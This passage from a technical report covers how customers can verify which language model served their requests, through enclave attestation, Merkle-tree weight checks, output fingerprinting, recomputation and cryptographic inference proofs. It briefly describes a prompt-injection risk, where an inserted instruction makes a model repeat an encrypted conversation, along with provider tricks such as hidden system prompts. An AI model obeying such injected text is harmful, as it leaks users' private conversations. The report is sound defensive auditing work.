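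#### A hash checked once

The simplest design stores w in the measured configuration and has the program hash the weight files before loading them. Developers can get a similar result by signing the files and checking the signature after the download.

Tinfoil rejected signatures because the host controls the disk. A malicious host could supply the right files for the check and different ones when the program reads them again to load the model. The program could avoid this by hashing the copy already in protected memory, but a reviewer would have to confirm that it does.

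Another option is to build the weights into the enclave's disk image, so that one measurement covers everything. Tinfoil decided against this too. Most of the image is the same for every model, so it preferred to maintain one common image and attach the weights separately.

#### A disk checked block by block

Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, checks the weights every time the machine reads them from disk. It relies on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. For a file with four blocks, b₁ to b₄, the calculation could be

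h₁₂ = H(H(b₁) ‖ H(b₂)),

h₃₄ = H(H(b₃) ‖ H(b₄)),

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

When the machine reads b₃, it needs only H(b₄) and h₁₂ to recompute the root. If the host has altered b₃ or either stored hash, the result won't match, so the machine can check one block without reading the rest of the file.

Modelwrap uses blocks of 4 kilobytes and combines 128 hashes at a time. Llama's 140 gigabytes make about 34 million blocks, and since 128⁴ is about 268 million, four levels of hashes are enough. The tree takes up

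1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

of the size of the weights, or about 0.8 percent, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. For Llama that is about 1.1 gigabytes, and the root is only 32 bytes.

dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, does the checking. Android phones have used it since 2013 to protect their system software. When the serving program asks for a block, dm-verity fetches it, hashes it and works up the hash tree to the root. If the result doesn't match the expected root, the program gets a read error instead of the data. The serving program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use the public version of vLLM, a common program for running language models.

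Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes how the root gets into the attestation:

1. Tinfoil writes the root into a configuration file and publishes the file.
2. It puts the file's hash into the kernel command line, the settings that the kernel receives at start-up. The hardware measures these settings.
3. As the enclave starts, it checks the configuration file against that hash.
4. It then attaches the disk of weights, and dm-verity checks every read against the root in the file.

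Anyone can verify a public model by downloading the same version from Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models, running Modelwrap on it and comparing the roots. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the package for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model. A clinic is unlikely to do this, but one outsider who publishes the result can save everyone else the work.

dm-verity's checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer when none of the data was already in memory. Such a load normally happens only when the server starts. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity does no more checks and the model runs at full speed.

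Customers normally verify Tinfoil's router, which then verifies the machine that runs the model. This second check is less strict than the others in Tinfoil's service, because the router's measured program ties each model name to a public code repository but accepts whichever signed release in that repository is the latest. If Tinfoil published a release of its Llama repository that contained another model's root, the router would apparently accept it without any change to its own measurement. The release would leave a trace in a public log. A careful client can also query the router for the release it has verified for each model, and look up the root in that release.

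#### Encrypted weights and a conditional key

A model's owner can also encrypt the weights and give the key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a developer preview of an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

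1. The model's builder writes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving programs. The builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the service that holds the key.
2. An enclave asks that service for a one-time challenge. It returns attestation evidence that includes the challenge and a temporary public key.
3. The service checks the evidence against the manifest. If it passes, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it.
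4. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts serving. It has to renew its permission regularly, and must stop and erase the key if the permission lapses.

The standard is for builders with customers who want to run the builders' secret models on their own machines. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Siddique as saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The proof that the enclave is acceptable goes to the service that holds the key, not to the person who reads the answer.

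A user who could see the manifest and the enclave's quote would learn that the enclave was eligible to receive the key to particular weights, but not whether it requested the key. An approved program that also accepts unencrypted weights could load a different model instead. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a guide to deploying encrypted models in a similar way, states that the arrangement doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, who may be the party a user suspects of substituting the model.

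The evidence shows which model answered if the measured program can load only the weights named in its configuration. For a secret model, Modelwrap can encrypt the disk and still use dm-verity to check it against a measured root.

The standard is also young, and no model ran in the public demonstration. The service released a key for an approved measurement and refused to release one for an altered measurement, but the attestation evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers. Pogorelec points out that the standard, like any scheme based on attestation, fails if an attacker has extracted the hardware's signing key.

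### Other changes that affect an answer

Even if the clinic has confirmed that the enclave loaded Meta's files, the operator could still alter the summary. The operator could add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original files. The operator could also change the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single text that the model reads, or the system prompt, which places standing instructions before the user's messages. Finally, the operator could change the sampling settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities, including how much chance is involved.

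| Change | Does the hash of the weight files change? | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Other weights | Yes | A weight commitment in the measured configuration, compared with one computed from the published files |
| Lower numerical precision | Only if the files on disk hold the rounded weights | The weight commitment, or the measured start-up options if the program rounds the weights while loading them |
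| An added adapter | No | A measured list of everything the program loads, and source code that accepts nothing else |
| A different chat template | Only if the hash also covers the template | A commitment to the whole model package, and the measured start-up options |
| A hidden system prompt | No | Differing request hashes if a gateway added it; the measured source and configuration if the model's machine did |
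| Changed sampling settings | Only if the hash also covers the default settings | Differing request hashes for a change at the gateway; the measured source, configuration and default settings for a change at the model's machine |
| Weights replaced after start-up | No | Source code and configuration showing whether a running server accepts new weights |

A weight hash can't always reveal that a model runs at reduced precision, so the configuration has to be measured too. If the operator stores a 4-bit version of Llama, which takes up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140, the hash is different and the clinic can tell. But some serving programs, including vLLM, can read the original files and round the weights while loading them onto the GPU. The files on disk then still match Meta's, and only the start-up options show the lower precision. Tinfoil also mentions that providers might shorten the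 model's context, the amount of text it can take into account, when traffic is heavy, which wouldn't change the hash either.

Modelwrap packages a model's configuration files with its weights, so editing a chat template in the package would change the root. The serving program might still accept a different template as a start-up option, so the measurement has to cover those options. The program also must not read settings later from a location the host controls, a fault that WhatsApp's enclaves had before Trail of Bits reported it.

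A hidden system prompt can change the output without any change to the model. An instruction to keep every summary under 20 words would save the operator money, but the patient's summary could then omit the line about penicillin. Phala's receipt would reveal the change if the gateway had added the instruction. It would show nothing unusual if the program on the model's machine had added it after decrypting the request, so the clinic would have to rely on somebody who had read that program.

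Encrypting the prompt doesn't prevent additions either. Miller reproduces a warning from KTibow, a security researcher, that Venice or Phala could get the model to repeat an encrypted conversation by inserting an instruction into it. A signed hash of the whole request, as the enclave received it, should expose the insertion if the client compares it with a hash of the request it sent.

Replacing the weights of a running server is the hardest change to detect. SGLang, another program for serving models, has a network route for updating weights without a restart. The route is supposed to require an administrator's password, but Miller found that NEAR AI's configurations never set one, and attackers used the server's unprotected routes in November 2026. Weights updated this way don't pass through the checked disk, and the measurement still describes the machine as it started, so a fresh quote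 would look the same before and after the change. Anyone reading the configuration could have seen that the password was missing, but not whether someone had used the route to change the model.

Testing the answers and cryptographically proving the calculation are two ways to try to show which model answered without relying on a measurement. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of the answers as a way to catch model substitution.

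### Closed models

The clinic can check Llama's hash because Meta published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret, so a customer who received a hash for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would have nothing to compare it with and couldn't tell whether it belonged to a much smaller model.

A hash can still show that the model has stayed the same. Tinfoil suggests this for private models. The owner packages the weights, the root hash appears in every attestation, and users can see whether it changes. If the clinic tested a closed model in March and approved it for summaries, an unchanged root in June would mean the same weights were still loaded. A provider could no longer switch to a cheaper model at busy times without changing the root, as long as the program could load only the committed weights.

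An unchanged root doesn't show that the model was the advertised one to begin with. A new root doesn't show whether the replacement is better, worse or the same model stored in a different format. A developer that updates its models often would have to explain each new root, and customers would have to trust the explanation.

A developer could also sign a statement that a particular root belongs to a particular model. This would help most when someone else runs the model. If the clinic bought access to a closed model through a cloud company, it could compare the root in the company's attestation with the one the developer had signed, and detect whether the company had substituted another model. The Weight Custody Manifest already contains a signed weight identifier that could serve this purpose.

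When the developer runs its own model, its signature on the statement shows only that the developer claims it is true. Publishing the statement in a log would still make it harder to give some customers a weaker model under the same name, because the developer would have to either publish a second root that everyone could see or serve weights that didn't match the first.

An outside auditor could link the root to independent test results. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room", an enclave to which a developer brings secret weights and an auditor brings a test. The auditor receives the results, with proof of what ran, and the weights never leave the enclave. If the auditor published the root along with the results, customers could check that the model serving them was the one tested. They still wouldn't know how the developer had trained it, but they would have some information about it that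 didn't come from the developer. Tinfoil was working on such evaluations with a researcher at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels.

### How far have the developers gone?

#### Anthropic

Anthropic had published research but no product. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanies the 2025 white paper it wrote with Pattern Labs, says the work is meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to prove that users' data stays private. It also says the research is at too early a stage to predict any specific features. The *OpenPcc* team notes that the white paper is an overview and doesn't provide a system that anyone could deploy.

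Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the model's owner can confirm which program receives the weights, but they make it optional to let users confirm which program receives their data. Even if users could confirm this, they would not learn which model answered.

The design Anthropic sketches might not identify the model even if customers could inspect the attestation. A small trusted program, the loader, decrypts data and passes it to the processor that runs the model. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected part, where Anthropic can change it often. The loader runs only signed programs, which several engineers have reviewed, but it doesn't depend on the details of any model's architecture. The same loader could presumably serve a large or small Claude model with the same measurement. Anthropic would have to add a weight commitment to show customers which model had answered.

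#### OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further towards a product, and on 25 November 2026 it began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the model processes them in "attested confidential environments", and that outsiders can verify the environments' security. The feature is in alpha, and OpenAI has not given a date for general release.

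Faisal's report is only about who can read the data. So is *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which says the product isolates customers' data while the model runs. Neither mentions a weight commitment or any other way to confirm which model answered. An attested environment could provide that confirmation, but a customer would need to see what the measurement covers.

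The companion system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across several requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will receive only the type and severity of a problem. This limits what OpenAI learns about the customer but provides no information about the model.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has pushed in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's rule that business customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic responded to the same concern with a scheme that stores the data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. A business could be satisfied with either company's privacy terms and still be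 unable to verify which model answered.

#### Cohere

Of the three, only Cohere makes a claim about the model itself in its documentation. It launched its encrypted service on 16 September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the software image, the model or the configuration changes the attestation measurements. If so, customers can check whether the model has stayed the same over time, in the sense described above.

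The more detailed documentation doesn't explain how this works for the weights. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists measurements of the firmware, the kernel, the main file system, the rules on which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware, but no hash of the weights. If the weights are stored inside the measured file system or an approved program package, a new model would change the measurements, as Cohere says. If the program fetches the weights separately, detecting a new model would require a further check.

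Cohere's stated priorities are also closer to privacy than to model identity. Its *Security Model* lists the substitution of tampered code among the threats attestation should detect, but doesn't mention substituted weights. Each response comes with a certificate covering the policy, the processors and the software. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to release the full serving software as open source so that auditors can confirm it doesn't leak data. They could then also check where the software gets its weights and whether it would reject the wrong ones.

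## Can the model be identified without trusting the protected hardware?

A user who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker's signing key can test the answers or ask the provider for a cryptographic proof of the calculation. Testing needs no help from the provider, so it also works on a gateway whose operator wants to hide which model it uses.

### Testing the answers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) is the audit of shadow APIs that helped prompt Guan's proposal for signed responses. It identified 17 of these services, which sell unofficial access to closed models, and 187 academic papers that had used them. Performance on the tested endpoints differed from the official API's by up to 47.21 percent, and 45.83 percent of the endpoints failed a fingerprint test. Some published results about a named model may therefore describe a different one.

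As in Wu and colleagues' study of gateways, poor performance alone doesn't prove that the model was substituted. A failed fingerprint test is more direct evidence, though a hidden instruction can also change how a model writes.

#### Fingerprints

To build a fingerprint test, the tester sends a fixed set of prompts to many known models and trains a classifier on their replies. The tester then sends the same prompts to the unknown service, and the classifier picks the closest match. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy, using as few as eight prompts.

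The clinic could run such a test in minutes, and would probably catch a gateway that answered every request with Qwen instead of Llama. The test is much weaker against a copy of Llama with rounded weights, which replies in nearly the same way. It also can't identify a model unless the tester has already collected replies from it. A gateway that recognises the test prompts can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

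#### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model. Let a and a′ be two answers from the service, b and b′ two from the reference copy, and s a score for how similar two texts are. The test computes

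D = E[s(a, a′)] + E[s(b, b′)] − 2E[s(a, b)],

where E stands for the average. If both sources run the same model in the same way, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other as closely as it resembles another from its own source, so D is close to zero. A different model, or the same model with different settings, pushes D up.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the distortions the team tried. The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

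Occasional substitution is much harder to catch. Suppose a prompt asks for a single word, and Llama replies "improving" 70 percent of the time, while a cheaper model does so 50 percent of the time. With 100 answers from each source, the gap of 20 percentage points is 2.9 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the gateway uses the cheaper model for only 5 percent of requests, the gap shrinks to one point. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap 20 times smaller takes about 400 times as many answers, or 40,000 from each source.

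*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes low rates of substitution as undetectable from the visible text alone. A tester with an unlimited budget could detect them, but few customers would pay for 40,000 test requests. Cai and colleagues likewise found that tests of the text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Some APIs also return the model's probabilities for the tokens it chose, which are more informative than the text. But Cai and colleagues found that ordinary numerical noise in production systems defeats tests based on these probabilities too.

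For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's official API, so a pass reveals nothing about what the developer itself is running.

#### Recomputing the tokens

Anyone with a copy of the weights can check an answer by running the model on the same input, but two honest runs may disagree. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that APIs give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its highest-scoring token. The same happens with open-source software on a user's own machine. Computers round floating-point results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which GPU routine runs and how many requests it handles at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that a single changed token changes every later one.

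The checker therefore feeds the letter and the summary that the clinic received into the reference copy, rather than generating a new summary to compare with the old one. The reference copy scores every token of the summary in one pass. Suppose at some point it gives "improving" a score of 8.31 and "resolving" 8.30. Rounding could easily swap their order, so the checker accepts either word. If the summary instead has a word there with a score of 5.10, rounding can't plausibly explain it.

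Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a dishonest provider could blame chance for a low-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fixing the seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices. The checker can then work out which token the random draw should have produced, apart from rounding differences. Within 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

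A provider can also send extra evidence with the answer. Solberg explains that in a scheme called TOPLOC, the provider hashes features of the model's intermediate values, and a checker that has the model compares them with its own, allowing for small differences.

Recomputation suits the clinic's case because Llama's weights are public. The clinic or a third party would need a machine with room for 140 gigabytes of weights, but only for the answers the clinic chose to check. The check could also expose a hidden system prompt that changed the summary, because the reference copy wouldn't have that prompt and would score the words differently. But all these methods need the weights, the full text the model received and the seed, according to Song, and a customer of a closed model never has them.

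### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the provider, who does have the weights, convince somebody who doesn't. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps:

1. The provider publishes a weight commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It expresses the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to write that way become tables of permitted inputs and outputs.
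3. For each request, it records every intermediate value and commits to those as well.
4. It shows that the committed values satisfy the equations, by answering random challenges about them.

The random challenges make checking much cheaper than redoing the work. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a grid of weights W by a list of numbers x. Take a tiny grid with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (5, 6). The correct result is

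y = (1 × 5 + 2 × 6, 3 × 5 + 4 × 6) = (17, 39).

The checker picks random multipliers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the two rows of W into one:

1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (7, 10).

Multiplying this row by x gives 7 × 5 + 10 × 6 = 95. Combining the two parts of the provider's result with the same multipliers gives 1 × 17 + 2 × 39 = 95, so the result passes. A result of (17, 40) would have given 97 and failed. If the multipliers come from a large enough range and the provider must answer before seeing them, it has almost no chance of finding a wrong result that passes. A real grid has thousands of rows, so once the checker has the combined row, checking a result takes a tiny fraction of the original work.

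*Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the client stores combined values, called challenge projections, and checks the server's multiplications as they arrive. For Llama 4, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes, compared with about 400 gigabytes for the full weights. The server does no work beyond running the model. The approach is most convenient for open models because someone has to compute the stored values from the weights.

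With a full proof, the client needs only the commitment and the proof, with no live exchange. The provider derives its random challenges from a hash of everything it has committed to. Changing any committed value would change the hash and therefore the challenges, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. If the system is also zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the equations hold.

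All this takes a lot of computation. The provider has to account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

#### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic staff built with researchers at several universities and companies. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Because it is a mixture of experts, the model uses only about 17 billion of those weights for any one token.

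The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. It then answers requests as usual and proves the answers later, in batches. The prover's work is proportional to the 17 billion weights in use rather than all 400 billion. It moves the weights through the GPU in segments, so a single H100 is enough.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these figures:

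| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prover's hardware | One H100, 24 CPU cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory |
| Speed | 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| GPU time | About 72 times that of ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| One-off download for the client | 6.5 megabytes |
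| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives a checking time of 17 seconds, and *Maverick* gives 21 seconds. Both figures are correct, but they are for different numbers of threads, as the last row shows.

The speed counts every token in the request, including the prompt, so it is easy to misread. A batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds, or roughly nine seconds per request. *Maverick* reports that a request on its own takes 58.8 seconds. This is still a large advance, since Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

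Solberg explains that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, because it has to keep the weights hidden. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new commitment.

#### What one FlashProve proof covers

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows which next token the committed model would rank highest. For the clinic's summary, that would confirm a single word or part of a word. Pogorelec describes FlashProve as proving much more, that one specific model generated one specific reply.

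A provider can choose to have every token of a stored reply checked, but each token then has to pass a looser test than being the model's first choice. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. If the provider cut off the clinic's summary just before the line about penicillin, the proof would still be valid.

The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model, which FlashProve derives from a 4-bit copy of the weights. On two sets of text, this version's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. A provider proving its answers would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version, or some answers correctly generated by the 16-bit model would fail the check.

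For a closed model, the commitment can show only that the same model is still answering. A hash of secret weights in an enclave's measurement has the same limit. Even for an open-weight model like Llama, an outsider couldn't recompute the commitment from Meta's files alone, because a commitment that hides the weights also depends on secret random values.

The clinic would also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Pogorelec reports that the team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them. The prover, the program that generates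 the proofs, hasn't been formally verified in this way. This matters less to the clinic, because a sound verifier would reject a bad proof whatever its cause, but a faulty prover could leak information about the weights.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve.

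#### Sable: proving the whole reply

Solberg's own system, Sable, also appeared in November 2026 and proves more about each answer. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and any random sampling, so it would fail if the provider had cut off the clinic's summary early. The sampling seed depends on a nonce from the client, which prevents the provider from trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

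Solberg tested Sable on three Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion weights, using a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, which would cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Sable took 398 seconds to handle 16,384 tokens at once for the same model, whereas FlashProve handles at most 1,024.

Sable and FlashProve have about the same overhead when each is compared with an 8-bit server. FlashProve's is 72 to 94 times the time for ordinary inference, and Sable's is about 90 times for a short answer to a 4,096-token prompt. Sable's headline figure is 41 to 50 times, but Solberg measured that against Sable's own serving program, which is slower than the 8-bit server.

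Sable's proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one CPU core. They are also not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. That rules Sable out for closed models, and Solberg sees it as a tool for auditors of open ones. For open models, the lack of secrecy helps because anyone can recompute the weight commitment from the published files.

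Like FlashProve, Sable requires the provider to serve a whole-number version of the model, and Solberg measured how much accuracy the model loses as a result. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions. It scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the original. These losses are modest, but ordinary 8-bit versions of the model lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU.

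#### FlashProve-Next: proving random parts of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next is an independent project, despite its name. It is meant to leave the provider's normal server unchanged, so that customers get the real model rather than a whole-number version. The provider commits in advance to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The server records intermediate values as it answers. A separate program later commits to this record and proves a random selection of steps, each to within the rounding error normal for that step.

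A calculation with a secretly added instruction would still match a commitment to the weights alone, but not a published commitment that also includes the hidden prompts.

If a fraction σ of the work behind an answer is bad, k random checks find some of it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Song sets σ to 0.5 by default. Each check then has at least an even chance of finding a fault in an answer that exceeds this threshold, so the chance that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could retry in private until it got a lucky selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a chance of at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. The system makes three such sets of checks, 315 in all.

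With this threshold, a provider could skip almost half of the work, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways to save money affect well over half. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the work wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

Even then, the clinic's main worry would remain. Song states that the system isn't designed to catch small text changes by a provider that has done all the computation honestly. If somebody changed one dose in the summary, the proof might well still pass.

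Song's main demonstration also used a model much smaller than those providers sell. It ran on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, while Llama 3.3 70B is more than 100 times as large. Producing the 8-mebibyte proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the demonstration used a weaker setting with 153 checks and a seed from outside. Tests on bigger models covered only reduced settings or parts of the system. Song has not yet proved that the fastest version hides the weights.

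| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a window of up to 1,024 | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping | Random parts of the work behind a reply |
| Model the provider must serve | Whole-number version | Whole-number version | Its normal model |
| Does the proof hide the weights? | Yes | No | Intended, but not yet proved for the fastest version |
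| Main demonstration | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Three Qwen models, 30 to 33 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights |
| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes | 106 to 477 mebibytes | 8 mebibytes |

Other researchers also accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) record a calculation in a Merkle tree and reveal only randomly chosen paths through it. On Llama-2-7B and a small image model, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts methods for computing on hidden data. One of its protocols ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system on a single pass through Llama-2-7B, but it does not give the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof.

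### Checking a random sample of requests

If proofs are too expensive for every answer, the clinic can ask for a few. Suppose a gateway substitutes another model for a fraction f of requests, and the clinic picks k requests at random and demands a proof for each. If a proof always exposes a substituted answer, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 5 percent of requests substituted and 60 proofs,

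P = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 ≈ 95 percent.

The number of proofs depends mainly on how often the gateway cheats:

| Share of requests substituted | Proofs needed for a 95 percent chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This is a big improvement on the two-sample test, which in the earlier example needed 40,000 answers from each source to detect a 5 percent rate. A single failed proof is enough for detection, while the two-sample test relies on finding a small change in an average.

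At FlashProve's proof size and checking speed, 60 proofs would total 1.1 gigabytes and take the clinic 17 to 21 minutes to check. The provider's extra GPU time, as a share of the total, depends on traffic. If the clinic sent 10,000 requests a month, proving 60 of them at 72 times the normal GPU time would add 43 percent to that month's GPU time. With 100,000 requests, 60 proofs would still be enough and would add only about 4 percent.

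#### The provider must not know which requests the clinic will check

A provider that knew in advance which 60 requests the clinic would check could run the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. So the clinic has to choose them after it has received all the answers. The provider also has to commit to each answer, for instance with a signed receipt, and keep whatever it needs to prove any of them later. The clinic should count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure, because otherwise a dishonest provider could claim a technical fault whenever the clinic picked a substituted answer.

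#### When a proof covers only one token

The calculation assumed that a proof always exposes a substituted answer. FlashProve's default proof might not, because a smaller model often picks the same next token as a larger one. If d is the chance that the two models differ at the token the proof covers, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ.

Suppose the models differ at one position in five, so that d = 0.2. With f = 0.05 and k = 60, the chance of catching the gateway falls to 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The clinic would need 299 proofs to raise it back to 95 percent.

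An honest provider could also fail the checks if it served the 16-bit model but proved its answers with FlashProve's whole-number version. At the disagreement rates Solberg cites, about four to six of 60 one-token checks would be mismatches. The clinic could treat a mismatch as evidence of substitution only if the provider had promised to serve the whole-number version.

For an open model such as Llama, the clinic can use the same sampling with recomputation instead of proofs. Somebody with a copy of the weights would score 60 randomly chosen summaries token by token. This takes 60 passes through the model, which is far less computation than 60 proofs, and the provider only has to disclose its seeds and settings.

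Whichever method the clinic uses, a clean sample is evidence about the service as a whole. It doesn't show that Llama wrote the summary of a particular patient's letter unless that summary was in the sample.

### Enclaves, tests and proofs compared

| Method | Cost | What the user has to trust | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave that binds the weights to its measurement | Special hardware and typically a slowdown of a few percent | The chip makers, and whoever reviewed the measured code | The program that answered could load only the committed weights |
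| Fingerprint or two-sample test | From eight requests to many thousands | The reference answers, and that the service treats test requests like any others | The service's answers generally resemble those of the named model |
| Recomputation | One pass through the model for each answer checked, and a copy of the weights | Whoever runs the reference copy | The named model could have produced this answer, within rounding error |
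| Cryptographic proof | Roughly 40 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The committed weights produced whatever part of the answer the proof covers |

Xia and colleagues prefer proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip maker. For now, proofs are hard to use for everyday requests because they take a lot of computation and require serving a whole-number model. An enclave can cover every answer with little extra computation, and it is the only method in the table that also hides the letter from the machine's operator.

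The clinic could combine an enclave with recomputation of a random sample. An attacker with a stolen signing key could fake the attestation, but a smaller model's summaries still wouldn't match the scores from Meta's weights. A customer of a closed model can't recompute outputs and, until developers offer proofs, has to choose between trusting an enclave and running statistical tests that can miss occasional substitution.

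## What have audits and breaches of these services shown?

An enclave can make every answer verifiable with little overhead, but only if its operators have set up a lot of software correctly. In 2026, outsiders repeatedly found faults in that setup. Some came to light when attackers exploited them, and volunteers or professional reviewers found others by reading the code.

Most of the faults found in these services exposed private data, or could have. No forged answer or receipt has come to light so far. For each case, the clinic needs to know whether its own checks would have warned it and whether anyone could have altered a summary or a receipt.

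### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and privacy settings had been ignored.

Each prompt contained canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that some were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, which logged every attempt to use the keys. Each secret went out in only one prompt, so if somebody used it, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and which model, gateway and privacy setting that prompt had gone through.

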